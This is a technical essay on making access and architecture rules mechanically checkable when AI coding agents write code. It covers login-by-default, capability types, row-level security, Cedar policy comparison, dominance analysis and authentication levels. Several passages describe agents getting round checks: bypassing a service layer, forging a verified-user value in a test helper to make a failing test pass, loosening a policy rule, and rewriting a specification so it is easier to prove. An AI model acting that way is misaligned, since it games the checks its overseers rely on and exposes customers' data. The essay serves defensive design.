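VirtusLab, a software company, tested boundaries more directly. It asked an agent ten times to build the same feature for handling orders. The code that receives requests was supposed to reach the database only through a service layer. The agent bypassed that layer in all ten runs without feedback, in seven when it worked in a loop, and in none when the loop included ArchUnit rules. The last result was expected, because the agent could not finish until the rules passed. The more informative result is that the agent found a passing design in all ten of those runs, although VirtusLab doesn't report whether the features worked.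 *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) also compared how well agents repaired violations with and without findings from an external checker.

### What an import graph misses

Checkers can miss even ordinary dependencies. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (2017) tested ten tools on Java code containing 34 kinds of dependency. The tools reported 77% of the dependencies on average, but results varied widely between them. Current versions may do better. A team can test its own checker by adding a forbidden import on a branch and confirming that the build fails.

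A Python program can build a module's name as a string at runtime and pass it to `importlib.import_module`, which leaves no import statement for a parser to find. The invoicing team could forbid `importlib` in `web`, but a program that supports plug-ins might need it.

Modules can also depend on each other through a database. Suppose the agent has `web` open its own connection to the invoice database, using the same general-purpose library as `storage`. The graph has no arrow from `web` to `storage`, but a change to the invoice tables will still break the home page. The team can prevent this with a forbidden contract that bans every module except `storage` from importing the library directly. Such rules are common. Of the 184 rules that Ghimire and Damian checked, 58 restricted access to an outside library. But the contract can't cover a separate reporting program that reads the same tables,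 because that program's code isn't in the graph.

Network calls cause a similar problem. If the company later turned `storage` into a separate service, `web could` send it a request directly. An import checker would miss the request because the service's address is only text in the code. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* extends the comparison to running systems by checking a written model against a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines.

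Other rules depend on what code is for. VS Code's instructions forbid components from changing each other by writing to each other's stored settings. Import paths don't show which component owns a setting, so *ContextCov* uses a model to check that rule. Models and import checks seem to catch different faults. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, a model's scores for following the rules correlated at only 0.21 with the results of automatic checks on the same generated programs. The paper concludes that the two methods complement each other, though errors in either method could explain some of the disagreement.

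Finally, an agent can misuse an interface that it is allowed to call. It could add a `run_query` function to `billing` that passes any database query to `storage`, and then write the home page's query in `web`. Every import follows the plan and the build passes, but `web` depends on the database layout again.

The export page without an ownership check doesn't change the module graph either, since every arrow the page needs is already there. The arrow from `web` to `auth` doesn't guarantee that each page checks for a login, because one page that calls `auth` is enough to create the arrow.

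## Designing the program so that access checks are hard to leave out

The export page doesn't compare accounts, but the program still runs, so reviewers and automated checks have to notice that a line is missing. The company could instead change the program so that code without the check fails or returns nothing. A suitable design would turn much of the behaviour rule into something a machine can check in seconds, such as a ban on calling one function or on adding pages to a list.

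### Checking every access and refusing by default

The principles behind such designs go back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight of them for computers that many people share. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore suspicious of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since.

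Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to start from no access and state the conditions that allow it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule that grants access tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain. If access is instead allowed by default, a faulty rule that denies it tends to admit people who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reprints these passages for a university course on computer security.

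*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, introduced a related idea, the reference monitor, which is a component that decides on every access. No request may bypass it, nobody may tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. A file lock or a named reviewer protects `auth` from tampering, and a narrow interface helps keep it small, but none of these measures makes a new page check access through `auth`.

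*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege, which gives each program only the rights it needs, had become routine, while complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, had "failed to thrive". One likely reason is that programmers usually add each check by hand.

### Requiring a login for every page not on a list

In the invoicing program, each page calls `auth` for itself. Agents often leave such calls out, and in DryRun's tests this was the main form of broken access control. The company can move the call into the one function that handles every request:

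```python
# web/entry.py
EXEMPT = {"/login", "/reset-password", "/help"}

def handle(request):
    page = find_page(request.path)
    if request.path in EXEMPT:
        return page(request, user=None)
    user = auth.verify(request.cookie)   # refuses without a valid session
    return page(request, user)
```

A new page now requires a login unless somebody adds its address to the list of public pages. An agent that forgets about logins therefore doesn't expose the page to people who haven't logged in. If the agent forgets to list a page that should be public, visitors can't open it, and somebody soon reports the problem.

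The build check compares the list on the agent's branch, E_new, with the list in the main code, E_old:

```
fail the build if E_new \ E_old ≠ ∅
```

The security team approves each new public page, so `web/entry.py` needs its own line in CODEOWNERS. The reviewer reads one added address and can ask why that page should be public. The list should contain full addresses, because a pattern such as `/help*` would also exempt a page added later at `/help-with-my-invoice`.

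The check doesn't examine what the exempt pages do. If an agent makes `/help` look up an invoice by number, the list of exempt pages stays the same and anyone can read the invoice. A separate service that doesn't use `handle` also isn't covered by the login requirement. The export page still leaks invoice 1042 because Dana has logged in, so ownership has to be enforced closer to the data.

### A value that only `auth` can create

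Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. A program can use a similar ticket to prove identity. A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text, and the company can define a new one called `VerifiedUser`. Only `auth` creates these values, after checking a session, and every function in `storage` that reads invoices requires one:

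```python
# storage/invoices.py
def get_invoice(user: VerifiedUser, number: int):
    return db.one(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND account = ?",
        number, user.account)
```

The condition on the account fixes the export page. If the function required a `VerifiedUser` but ignored the account, it would confirm that Dana had logged in and then return the rival bakery's invoice. With the condition, the database finds no invoice 1042 in account 12, so there is nothing to export, even though the new function in `billing` never compares accounts. An exempt page such as `/help` has no `VerifiedUser` to pass, so it can't use this function to read invoices.

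The behaviour rule now depends on two facts about the code: only `auth` creates a `VerifiedUser`, and every function in `storage` that reads invoices uses one to select the account. A lint rule can enforce the first by searching for calls outside `auth` that create the value. Some languages can also make the constructor private, much as package visibility in a build system limits who may use a module. Somebody has to check the second by reviewing the functions in `storage`, but that is one small module. The company should put the type in its own small module, because `storage` has to refer to it and the agreed structure doesn't let `storage` import `auth`.

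Google has used this approach for more than a decade, mainly against other kinds of fault. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) gives the example of SQL injection. To keep a visitor's text out of database commands, Google's database functions accept only a `TrustedSqlString`, and the functions that build one accept only text that a programmer wrote in the source code. Programmers have to pass visitors' input separately, as data, and code that mixes it into a query doesn't compile.

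An automated check forbids direct use of the old database functions. If a module needs them, Google's experts review the whole module and add it to an allowlist. The error message points other developers to the safe version.

Kern says that hundreds of applications using these database functions have had no reported SQL injection faults in over ten years. Hundreds of web applications built on similar principles together average less than one report a year of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run the attacker's code. Such low numbers across so many applications are strong evidence that the method prevents these faults, although some faults may go unreported and Google made other security improvements over the same period.

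Access rules are harder to put in a shared library than safe queries. A safe query follows the same pattern everywhere, so a small team at Google can maintain libraries for thousands of developers. The rule about who may see an invoice is specific to each company, so each has to write its own `storage` functions and may get them wrong.

Kern designed the method for well-meaning developers who make mistakes, and says it isn't meant for untrusted ones. A determined programmer could turn a visitor's text into a `TrustedSqlString` by looking up each character in a table of constants, though Kern says trusted developers are very unlikely to do this. An agent trying to get a failing test to pass might create a `VerifiedUser` in a test helper and then import the helper into `billing`. The lint rule would catch a plain call, but Python offers many ways to disguise one. Kern notes that in dynamic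 languages, the privacy of a value often depends on little more than a naming convention.

### Letting the database filter the rows

The ownership condition in `get_invoice` still depends on somebody writing it into each query. With row-level security, a feature of databases such as PostgreSQL, the team writes the condition once and the database applies it to every query on the table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

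CREATE POLICY own_account ON invoices
  USING (account = current_setting('app.account')::int);
```

Before running a customer's queries, `storage` sets `app.account` to the account in the `VerifiedUser`. When this is 12, Dana's account, even `SELECT * FROM invoices` returns only Dana's invoices. If the code doesn't set an account, the query fails. An agent can therefore add functions to `storage` that omit the ownership condition without exposing another customer's invoices.

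Row-level security also filters ordinary queries that `web` sends through a general `run_query` function. However, a query can itself change `app.account`, so the policy protects against forgotten conditions but not against deliberate evasion.

Teams can make two mistakes with this feature. In PostgreSQL, administrators' accounts always bypass a table's policies, and the table's owner bypasses them unless the team turns on a setting that forces them. If the invoicing program connects as the owner without that setting, it receives every row even though the policy appears to be in place. Programs also reuse database connections, so `storage` has to limit the account setting to a single transaction. Otherwise the next customer's request might run with Dana's account number. A test can catch both mistakes by sending a deliberately unfiltered query for account 12, then a query with no account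 set, on the same connection the live program uses.

| Design | New page with no login check | Export page with no ownership check | What the team has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login by default | Refuses strangers | Leaks the invoice | The exempt list hasn't grown |
| Verified-user value | Can't call `storage` | Finds no invoice | Only `auth` creates the value, and `storage` uses it in every invoice query |
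| Row-level security | Query fails | Finds no invoice | The policy covers every customer table, and the program can't bypass it |

### Old code and exemptions

These designs are easy to adopt in a new program but harder to add to an existing one, where every function that reads invoices needs a new input, as does all the code that calls it. A mistake in that migration could create an access fault.

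If the team records existing calls to the old functions as a baseline, it can block new calls and convert the existing ones gradually. Kern offers some support for starting with new code. After Android's developers began to prioritise languages that prevent memory errors, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the existing code stayed in the older languages. The comparison is imperfect because an old function that returns any invoice remains dangerous for as long as new code can call it, so the team should block new calls first.

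Google's experience gives a rough idea of the work involved for a larger program. One product team with a few dozen front-end developers took about a year to clean up code that was open to a type of cross-site scripting. Outside researchers reported ten such faults in the year before the work began, two during the work, and one in the year after.

Some code also has a good reason to skip the normal check. The invoicing company sends payment reminders every night, when no customer has logged in. The reminder program could use a function that returns only the email addresses and due dates of unpaid invoices, and that no other code can import. This would be safer than the quick solution of creating a special `VerifiedUser` that can read every account, because an agent with a difficult task may use that `VerifiedUser` too.

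Exemptions accumulate when adding one is easier than removing one. At Google, security experts have to approve each new exemption, and this hasn't overwhelmed them. During the early rollout of Google's rules for browser code, the experts received fewer than eight requests a week from the whole company. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption. Google has a shared repository and a dedicated team, which most companies lack. But in a program with four modules, the list of exemptions should be short enough for one person to reread the whole list every few months.

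### Keeping the access policy apart from the code

Letting accountants see their clients' invoices is harder with these designs, because the company has to change the condition in every `storage` function or write a more complicated database policy.

In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe an Amazon language of the same name for writing access rules outside the application. The program sends each request to Cedar's engine, which allows or denies it. They argue that rules embedded in ordinary code are easy to get wrong and hard to audit, and that adding a new kind of user means changing code in many places. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among Cedar's users.

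The invoicing policy needs two rules. The `principal` is the user who makes the request, and the `resource` is the invoice.

```
// Rule 1: customers can view their own account's invoices.
permit (principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
when { principal.account == resource.account };

// Rule 2: accountants can view their clients' invoices.
permit (principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
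when { principal.isAccountant &&
       principal.clients.contains(resource.account) };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule allows. A policy can also contain `forbid` rules, which override every `permit`. The order of the rules makes no difference, so moving a line can't weaken the policy, unlike in a CODEOWNERS file.

Priya is an accountant whose firm has account 50. Dana's bakery, account 12, is one of the firm's clients. Suppose Priya reports that a new client's invoices are missing. They are missing because nobody has added the client to her list, but the agent makes a shorter change. It deletes the second condition from rule 2, which leaves only `principal.isAccountant`.

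| Request | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dana views invoice 1041 (account 12) | allow | allow |
| Dana views invoice 1042 (account 31) | refuse | refuse |
| Priya views invoice 1041 (account 12) | allow | allow |
| Priya views invoice 1042 (account 31) | refuse | **allow** |

A test suite with only the first three requests would pass. Cedar's analysis tools don't depend on somebody thinking of the fourth, because they turn both policies into logical formulas. Let o mean that the user and the invoice have the same account, a that the user is an accountant, and c that the invoice's account is on the user's client list. ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not".

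```
old  =  o ∨ (a ∧ c)
new  =  o ∨ a

newly permitted  =  new ∧ ¬old
                 =  (o ∨ a) ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬(a ∧ c)
                 =  a ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬c
```

The last line describes an accountant looking at an invoice that belongs neither to the accountant's account nor to a client. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for a user and an invoice that fit this description. It finds a case like Priya and invoice 1042, which the tool reports as a concrete request. If the agent had only reworded the rule, the solver would have shown that no such request exists for any possible user or invoice.

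AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that makes the comparison in both directions and gives one of four verdicts:

| New policy allows something the old one refused | Old policy allowed something the new one refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | Equivalent |
| yes | no | More permissive |
| no | yes | Less permissive |
| yes | yes | Incomparable |

A merge gate can accept equivalent policies automatically and require the security team's approval for any that add access. Changes that remove access deserve attention too. In an AWS example, a photo-sharing site lets owners see all their own photos and lets everyone see public image files. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones, including a `forbid` rule for private files. The new version looks equivalent, but the tool reports it as less permissive because the `forbid` rule also stops owners from seeing their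 own private photos.

The comparison covers only the policy. If the agent adds an export page that never calls Cedar, the policy hasn't changed and the verdict is still "equivalent". The company therefore still needs complete mediation, which it could get by having every `storage` function that returns invoices call Cedar first. The program must also send Cedar correct facts, because even a correct rule gives the wrong answer if the account number is wrong.

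### What has been proved about Cedar

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved properties of the engine and of the validator, which checks a policy against a description of the program's data. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any rule that causes an error. A `forbid` rule that refers to a misspelled field would therefore stop forbidding anything. The validator catches this kind of mistake before the policy goes into use.

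Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, extends the proofs to the tools that analyse policies. The proofs establish two properties, on the assumption that the solver itself works correctly:

- *Soundness.* If the tool finds no newly permitted request, then none exists.
- *Completeness.* If the tool reports such a request, the new policy really does allow it and the old one really didn't.

Completeness means no false alarms, a guarantee that ContextCov's generated checks lack. Building the models took 158 hours, and proving them correct took another 505. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation from policies to formulas. Writing five analyses and proving them correct then took one working day. When Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers, it found redundant rules, or rules that others had made pointless, in three of them. A typical query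 took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

The live service runs a separate Rust version, which the proofs don't cover directly. Instead, Amazon runs both versions on random inputs every day and compares the results. This could miss a rare bug, but it is far more scrutiny than most companies give their access checks.

Comparing a new policy with the old one also preserves any mistake in the old one. The company can avoid this by writing down a permanent requirement, for example that only the owner or the owner's accountant may view an invoice, and using the solver to check each new policy against it.

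### When proofs become cheap

A solver can answer these questions about Cedar because its designers kept the language small. The rest of the invoicing program is ordinary Python, and no tool can automatically answer every such question about Python code. Somebody has to construct a proof, which used to take too much work for nearly all software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, and the proof of the CompCert compiler took about three.

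AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to prove programs correct. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove one stage of a compiler correct without any human-written proof code. It used the proof of a closely related stage as a template, and that proof had taken experts several months. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten agents that built a small programming language and proved 52 theorems about it in a weekend. Agents can also work on existing programs. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) ran them on three real codebases, where they produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

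*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) covers the software most similar to the code in `auth`. It reports on security software that agents wrote and proved, at a cost 20 to 40 times lower than before. While building an encrypted connection, an agent swapped two fields in the key calculation. Every proof passed, but the first encrypted message to a standard program failed. The proofs missed the error because nobody had specified the order of the fields.

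Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, discuss a similar limit in lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents helped prove correct. A search with Claude ran the program 105 million times and found two bugs, both in code the proof didn't cover.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of what to prove matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 500 real issues from Python projects and varied who supplied the specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. They repeated the tests with three proof tools, so the results below are given as ranges.

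| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% |
| A specification it wrote itself, and a proof tool | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| A correct specification, and a proof tool | 94.0% to 96.2% |

Part of the improvement came from the correct specification revealing which functions to change, but the specification still added about seven percentage points beyond that information alone. In a separate test, only 56% of the agent's own specifications passed an audit. The auditors were language models, so this figure is approximate. The most common failure was to describe some of the required behaviour correctly and leave out the rest.

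The same could easily happen with invoices. An agent that has to prove the program safe might choose this statement:

```
for every user u and invoice number n:
    if get_invoice(u, n) returns an invoice,
    its account is u's account
```

The statement is true of the `get_invoice` function above, and the proof might be flawless. But it doesn't cover a separate export function that reads the database in its own way. A stronger statement would cover everything the program sends:

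```
for every response the program sends to a user u:
    every invoice in it belongs to u's account
```

This rule is much harder to prove, because it covers every page, file and email. It also becomes wrong once the company lets accountants see their clients' invoices, and neither a solver nor a proof checker can detect that the company now wants a different rule. Cedar's security documentation likewise makes its developers responsible for evaluating policies correctly and users responsible for writing the policies they want. The security team should therefore own the specification as well as the policy, because an agent that can edit the specification can replace it with something easier to prove.

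## Why login and access rules are hard to write as mechanical checks

People who favour automatic checks want to treat access rules like import rules: write the rule once, run it on every change and fail the build if the code breaks it. Others agree that this works for imports but doubt that it can work for access rules, such as requiring a login check on every path to an invoice, or ensuring that a refactor (an edit meant to reorganise code without altering what it does) doesn't change who can log in. They argue that these rules depend on what the company intends, which a general-purpose tool can't read from the code.

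### Does every path pass a login check?

Static analysis examines code for faults without running it. Many static analysis tools use a control-flow graph, which shows each step of a program as a point, with an arrow to every step that may run next. A step d dominates a step n if every path from the start to n goes through d. The login rule then becomes the precise claim that `auth.verify` dominates the query that fetches an invoice.

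Suppose an agent adds a spreadsheet download to the invoice page and puts the new code above the login check. The left graph shows the result, and the right graph shows a repaired version.

```
Faulty                               Repaired

start                                start
  │                                    │
  ▼                                    ▼
file wanted? ──yes──┐                auth.verify
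  │ no              │                  │
  ▼                 │                  ▼
auth.verify         │                file wanted? ──yes──┐
  │                 │                  │ no              │
  ▼                 │                  ▼                 │
query  ◄────────────┘                query  ◄────────────┘
```

A tool can work out Dom(n), the set of steps that dominate n, from the steps that lead directly to n:

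```
Dom(start) = {start}
Dom(n)     = {n} ∪ ⋂ Dom(p)     over every step p with an arrow to n
```

In the faulty version, arrows reach the query from `auth.verify` and from the question about the file, so

```
Dom(query) = {query} ∪ ( {start, file wanted?, auth.verify}
                         ∩ {start, file wanted?} )
           = {query, start, file wanted?}
```

The build fails because `auth.verify` is missing from the set. The repaired version includes it, so the build passes. The tool covers every path in the graph without needing a test request, including paths nobody thought to try.

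The program can never take some of those paths. If one condition requires x > 1 and a later one requires x < 0, no request can satisfy both, but the graph still contains the path. A solver can rule out many such paths, which reduces false alarms but slows the analysis.

The larger problem is that dominance only confirms that a check is present. On the export page, `auth.verify` dominates the query, and Dana can still download the rival bakery's invoice. The team could also require a function called `check_owner` to dominate every return of an invoice. An agent could satisfy that rule with this code:

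```python
check_owner(user, invoices[0])
return make_spreadsheet(invoices)
```

Dana asks for invoices 1041 and 1042. The code checks that Dana owns 1041, then returns both without checking 1042. A stricter tool could trace each invoice from the ownership check to the return, but it would still rely on `check_owner` making the right comparison.

*A Survey of Prevent and Detect Access Control Vulnerabilities* (2023) cites a 2011 ranking of dangerous software faults that listed missing authorization sixth and improper authorization fifteenth. A dominance check, which tests whether every path to a sensitive operation first passes through an authorization check, helps with the missing kind but does little to catch authorization checks that are present but wrong.

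### A rule that each company defines for itself

*ABSENTIA* writes an access policy as a relation, permitted(u, r), which is true if user u may act on resource r. Three companies could have the same invoice page and three different relations:

```
customers only             permitted(u, r)  ⇔  u.account = r.account
customers and accountants  permitted(u, r)  ⇔  u.account = r.account

or r.account ∈ u.clients
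shared documents           permitted(u, r)  ⇔  u is logged in
```

The rule against SQL injection, by contrast, is the same in every program. A visitor's text must not reach the database in a form that changes the command. A toolmaker can list the functions that read visitors' input and the functions that run database commands, then look for data flowing from the first group to the second. The same lists work for every program that uses those functions.

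*ABSENTIA* illustrates the difference with two functions from one invoicing application, both behind the same login check. One pastes the visitor's search text into a query, which is a fault in any application. The other fetches an invoice by its number alone, but the same code would be correct in a company that treats invoices as shared documents.

Commercial and open-source analysers include some authorization rules, but these look for the guard that a particular web framework normally uses. That guard can be present but enforce the wrong relation between user and resource, which helps explain why CodeQL and Semgrep, two such analysers, found none of the 30 real access faults in ABSENTIA's benchmark.

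A company that writes its own relation down, for example as a Cedar policy, gives a tool something to compare the code with.

### A missing check may be somewhere else

A line in `billing` that fetches an invoice by number is a fault only if nothing else in the program limits customers to their own invoices. The entry function, the function in `storage`, or a row-level policy in the database might enforce that limit. The export function leaks invoices in the original program but stops leaking them after the redesign makes `storage` filter by account, even though the export function's code is the same in both versions.

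Confirming that a check is missing requires looking at the whole program. A tool that reads one function at a time can only report every fetch of a record by its number or report none of them. In a program with 40 such fetches, reporting them all might mean 39 false alarms for one real fault.

*Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Sun, Xu and Su, 2011) describes a case where the access check was in another file. In AWCM, a system for managing websites, administrator pages got their access check by including `control/common.php`. The database backup page instead included `common.php`, which had no check, so any user who typed the page's address could read the whole database. The line looked normal, and 46 protected pages had nearly the same one.

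The same dependence on distant code makes some pairs of edits dangerous. An agent tidying `billing` might delete an account comparison because `storage` already makes one. Later, another agent might remove the comparison in `storage`, assuming that `billing` still makes its own. Either deletion is harmless if the other check is still there, but a reviewer who sees only the second diff can't tell that the first check is gone.

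### Proving that a refactor changed nothing

A team that can't state its access rules might settle for the simpler requirement that the refactored login code still do whatever the old code did. This avoids defining permitted(u, r), but it requires showing that the two versions behave the same on every possible input, which computer scientists call program equivalence.

No tool can decide equivalence for all programs. To see why, take any program P that doesn't touch the login system, and build this new version of the login function:

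```python
def new_login(request):
    run(P)
    return old_login(request)
```

`new_login` gives the same answers as `old_login` if P finishes, and never answers if P runs forever. A tool that could always tell whether the two functions are equivalent could therefore always tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. For any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Only sends invoices to their owners" and "refuses expired sessions" are both such properties.

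The theorem covers only a program's behaviour, so it does not affect questions about the program's text, such as whether `web` contains an import of `storage`. It also does not stop anyone from proving a fact about one particular program. It allows a tool that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that errs only in a known direction, for example by rejecting some safe programs but never accepting an unsafe one. A small enough language, such as Cedar, can avoid the problem altogether.

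Tools that attempt hard questions about login and access rules may not finish. Tamarin Prover, a program for analysing login and encryption protocols, can test whether an attacker could tell two versions of a protocol apart. Its *Property Specification* documentation notes that some of these proofs take very long or never end.

#### Comparing versions function by function

Regression verification makes the problem smaller by using the fact that successive versions of a program are usually similar. The method pairs each old function with its new version, starting with functions that call no others. For each pair, a solver searches for an input on which the two give different results. If it proves that there is none, it can treat both versions as the same unknown function when it compares their callers, without examining their code again.

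Suppose that an agent rewrites the test for an expired session, with times in whole seconds:

```python
# old
def expired(last_seen, now):
    return now - last_seen > 1800

# new
def expired(last_seen, now):
    return now >= last_seen + 1800
```

The solver looks for values that make exactly one of these true, and finds last_seen = 0 and now = 1800. After exactly 30 minutes without activity, the old code keeps the session open and the new code ends it. This difference is harmless, but a strict equivalence check fails on it. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the new behaviour. The team also has to decide which outputs the check should compare. For example, a refactor that makes login faster changes its timing, and few teams would want to reject it for that.

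The method works best on short functions that do arithmetic and comparisons. Loops need extra work, and a call to a database, a clock or an outside library needs a model of how that component behaves. The solver may also report a difference for inputs that the rest of the program never supplies.

#### Replaying recorded requests

A method that takes less work is to record real requests, send them to the old and new versions of the code, and compare the responses. Both versions start from copies of the same database and use the same simulated clock. The comparison has to ignore values that should differ, such as new session secrets. If the agent raised the session limit to 30 days, the old version would refuse any recorded request that arrived after 45 minutes of inactivity, and the new version would accept it.

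The replay would probably miss the one-second difference in `expired`, because a recording may contain no request at exactly 1,800 seconds. More seriously, most recorded requests come from customers doing what they are allowed to do, so a fault that lets Dana open a rival's invoice changes none of those responses. The team can add requests that should fail by resending each customer's requests with another customer's cookie. *ABSENTIA* notes that security testers already find access faults this way, by comparing what different accounts receive.

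### Rules about one run and rules that compare runs

When `billing` compares the account on an invoice with Dana's, it acts as a run-time monitor: it observes a step that the program is about to take and can stop it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such monitors can and cannot enforce. A monitor sees the steps taken so far in the current run. It has no information about the future or about what would have happened with different inputs. A policy that it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

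- The policy judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once the beginning of a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every forbidden run breaks the policy after a finite number of steps.

A policy that says some bad thing never happens is called a safety property. Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties, and noted that they can't enforce all of them. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is a single forbidden operation. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not one, because the answer might always come later. Adding a ten-second limit makes it a safety property, but a monitor still can't make a slow database respond in time.

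Rules about what people can infer fail the first condition. Suppose the login page answers every failed attempt with "Wrong email or password". To make the message more helpful, an agent changes it to "No account uses this email" when the address isn't registered. Anyone who knows a person's email address can now find out whether it has an account. A monitor that examines one response at a time can't detect this leak, because it comes from the difference between two responses.

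Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general theory of such rules. Let T be the set of all runs that a program can produce. An ordinary rule is a set P of allowed runs, and the program satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of allowed programs, each represented by its whole set of runs, and the program satisfies it if T ∈ H. The rule for the login page compares pairs of runs:

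```
for all runs t1 and t2 in T:
    if both are failed logins that differ only in
    whether the email address has an account,
    then the visitor sees the same response in both
```

A refactored version that does only things the old version could also do still satisfies every ordinary rule the old one satisfied, because a subset of T is still inside P. But it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among them. An observer who sees a 1 can't conclude anything about the secret, because the program could have output 1 whatever the secret was. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original couldn't do, but it reveals the secret every time.

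Rules like this can still be checked mechanically. The login rule compares only two runs, so a tool can analyse two copies of the program side by side. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the languages for stating such rules and the methods for checking and monitoring them. An ordinary test can also send one known and one unknown address and compare the pages, which would catch the new message.

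Alternatively, the team can replace the rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent information leaks actually enforce some stronger policy. Here, the stricter rule could be that every failed login returns the same fixed page. That closes this leak, but the response time may still reveal whether an address has an account if the program runs its slow password calculation only for addresses that do.

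### What "authenticated" means

Even "the user is authenticated" needs a definition before anyone can check it. *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) distinguishes several meanings of authentication, each stricter than the one before. *Symbolic verification of cryptographic protocols using Tamarin* (Basin, 2018) states four of them for a party that completes a login and wants to know what the other party did.

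Suppose the bakery runs its own login service, and `auth` accepts signed messages from it. The table gives the four levels as they apply to `auth`.

| Level | What `auth` can conclude when a login completes | A login that meets this level but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | The login service has been active at some point | The service has only ever signed messages for the payroll program, and `auth` accepts one |
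| Weak agreement | The service has also been active in a login that it believed was with `auth` | An attacker changes the account number in an unsigned part of the message |
| Non-injective agreement | The service also had the expected role and agrees on the contents of the message | An attacker sends a genuine message a second time |
| Injective agreement | Each completed login also matches a separate run of the service | |

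The last attack is a replay. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson (2023), in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, write these levels as formulas about two kinds of event. Running(b, a, m) means that b takes part in a login, apparently with a, using the data m. Commit(a, b, m) means that a completes a login, apparently with b, using m. In words, the two strictest levels are:

```
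Non-injective:  every Commit(a, b, m) has a matching Running(b, a, m)
Injective:      the same, and no other Commit uses the same m
```

Let m be the signed message "Dana, account 12, for the invoicing program". An attacker finds a copy in a log file.

```
09:00  Running(login service, auth, m)    the service signs m for Dana
09:01  Commit(auth, login service, m)     Dana logs in
09:20  Commit(auth, login service, m)     the attacker sends m again
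```

Both commits match the event at 09:00, so non-injective agreement holds. The signature is genuine, the message was meant for `auth`, and nobody has altered it. Injective agreement fails because two completed logins depend on one run of the service, and the attacker now has a session as Dana.

The usual defence against replay is a single-use nonce, which `auth` creates for each login and the service includes in the signed message. If an agent removed the list of used nonces to simplify the code, ordinary logins would still work. A dominance check would also pass, because the program would still verify the signature before opening a session.

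Always requiring the strictest level can reject a protocol that works as its designers intended. Wilson and colleagues give the example of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Normally only the website proves its identity, so the site can't establish who the visitor is, and the connection fails weak agreement and every stricter level. Wilson and colleagues therefore define one-way versions of the two strictest levels.

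They also point out that an earlier formal analysis of TLS 1.3 used a definition equivalent to the one-way non-injective level, so its proof didn't rule out replay attacks, though that doesn't mean such attacks work. Even specialists can prove a weaker property than a reader might assume, so a developer who writes "must authenticate the user" in an instruction file leaves much unspecified. Once somebody chooses a level, a protocol prover can mechanically check whether a model of the protocol meets it, but the code in `auth` may not match that model.

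### How much approximate rules catch

Supporters of mechanical checks can accept all of this and still argue that an imperfect check can be worth running. Two research projects from before the era of language models support this argument, and neither required anyone to write out the full policy.

#### Learning rules from the code's own habits

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for faults in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD, where thousands of conventions existed only in the code. They started from templates with blanks, such as "a must be paired with b", and had a tool fill the blanks from the code. They used one template to check whether security check Y protects operation X.

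Some faults show up as contradictions in the code. An operating system's kernel must use special copying routines to read memory at an address that a user's program supplies, and must not read it directly, because the address may be malicious. If the code passes an address to one of those routines, the programmer evidently thought the address was unsafe, so using the same address directly elsewhere must be a mistake. In one Linux driver, the programmer copied the user's data to a safe place but then passed the original, unsafe address to the next function.

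This check found 35 security faults. For the two system versions with complete counts, it reported 30 real faults and 19 false alarms, so about two in five reports were wrong. That rate is tolerable for faults that could let an attacker take over a computer, but developers would probably resent a merge gate that was wrong so often.

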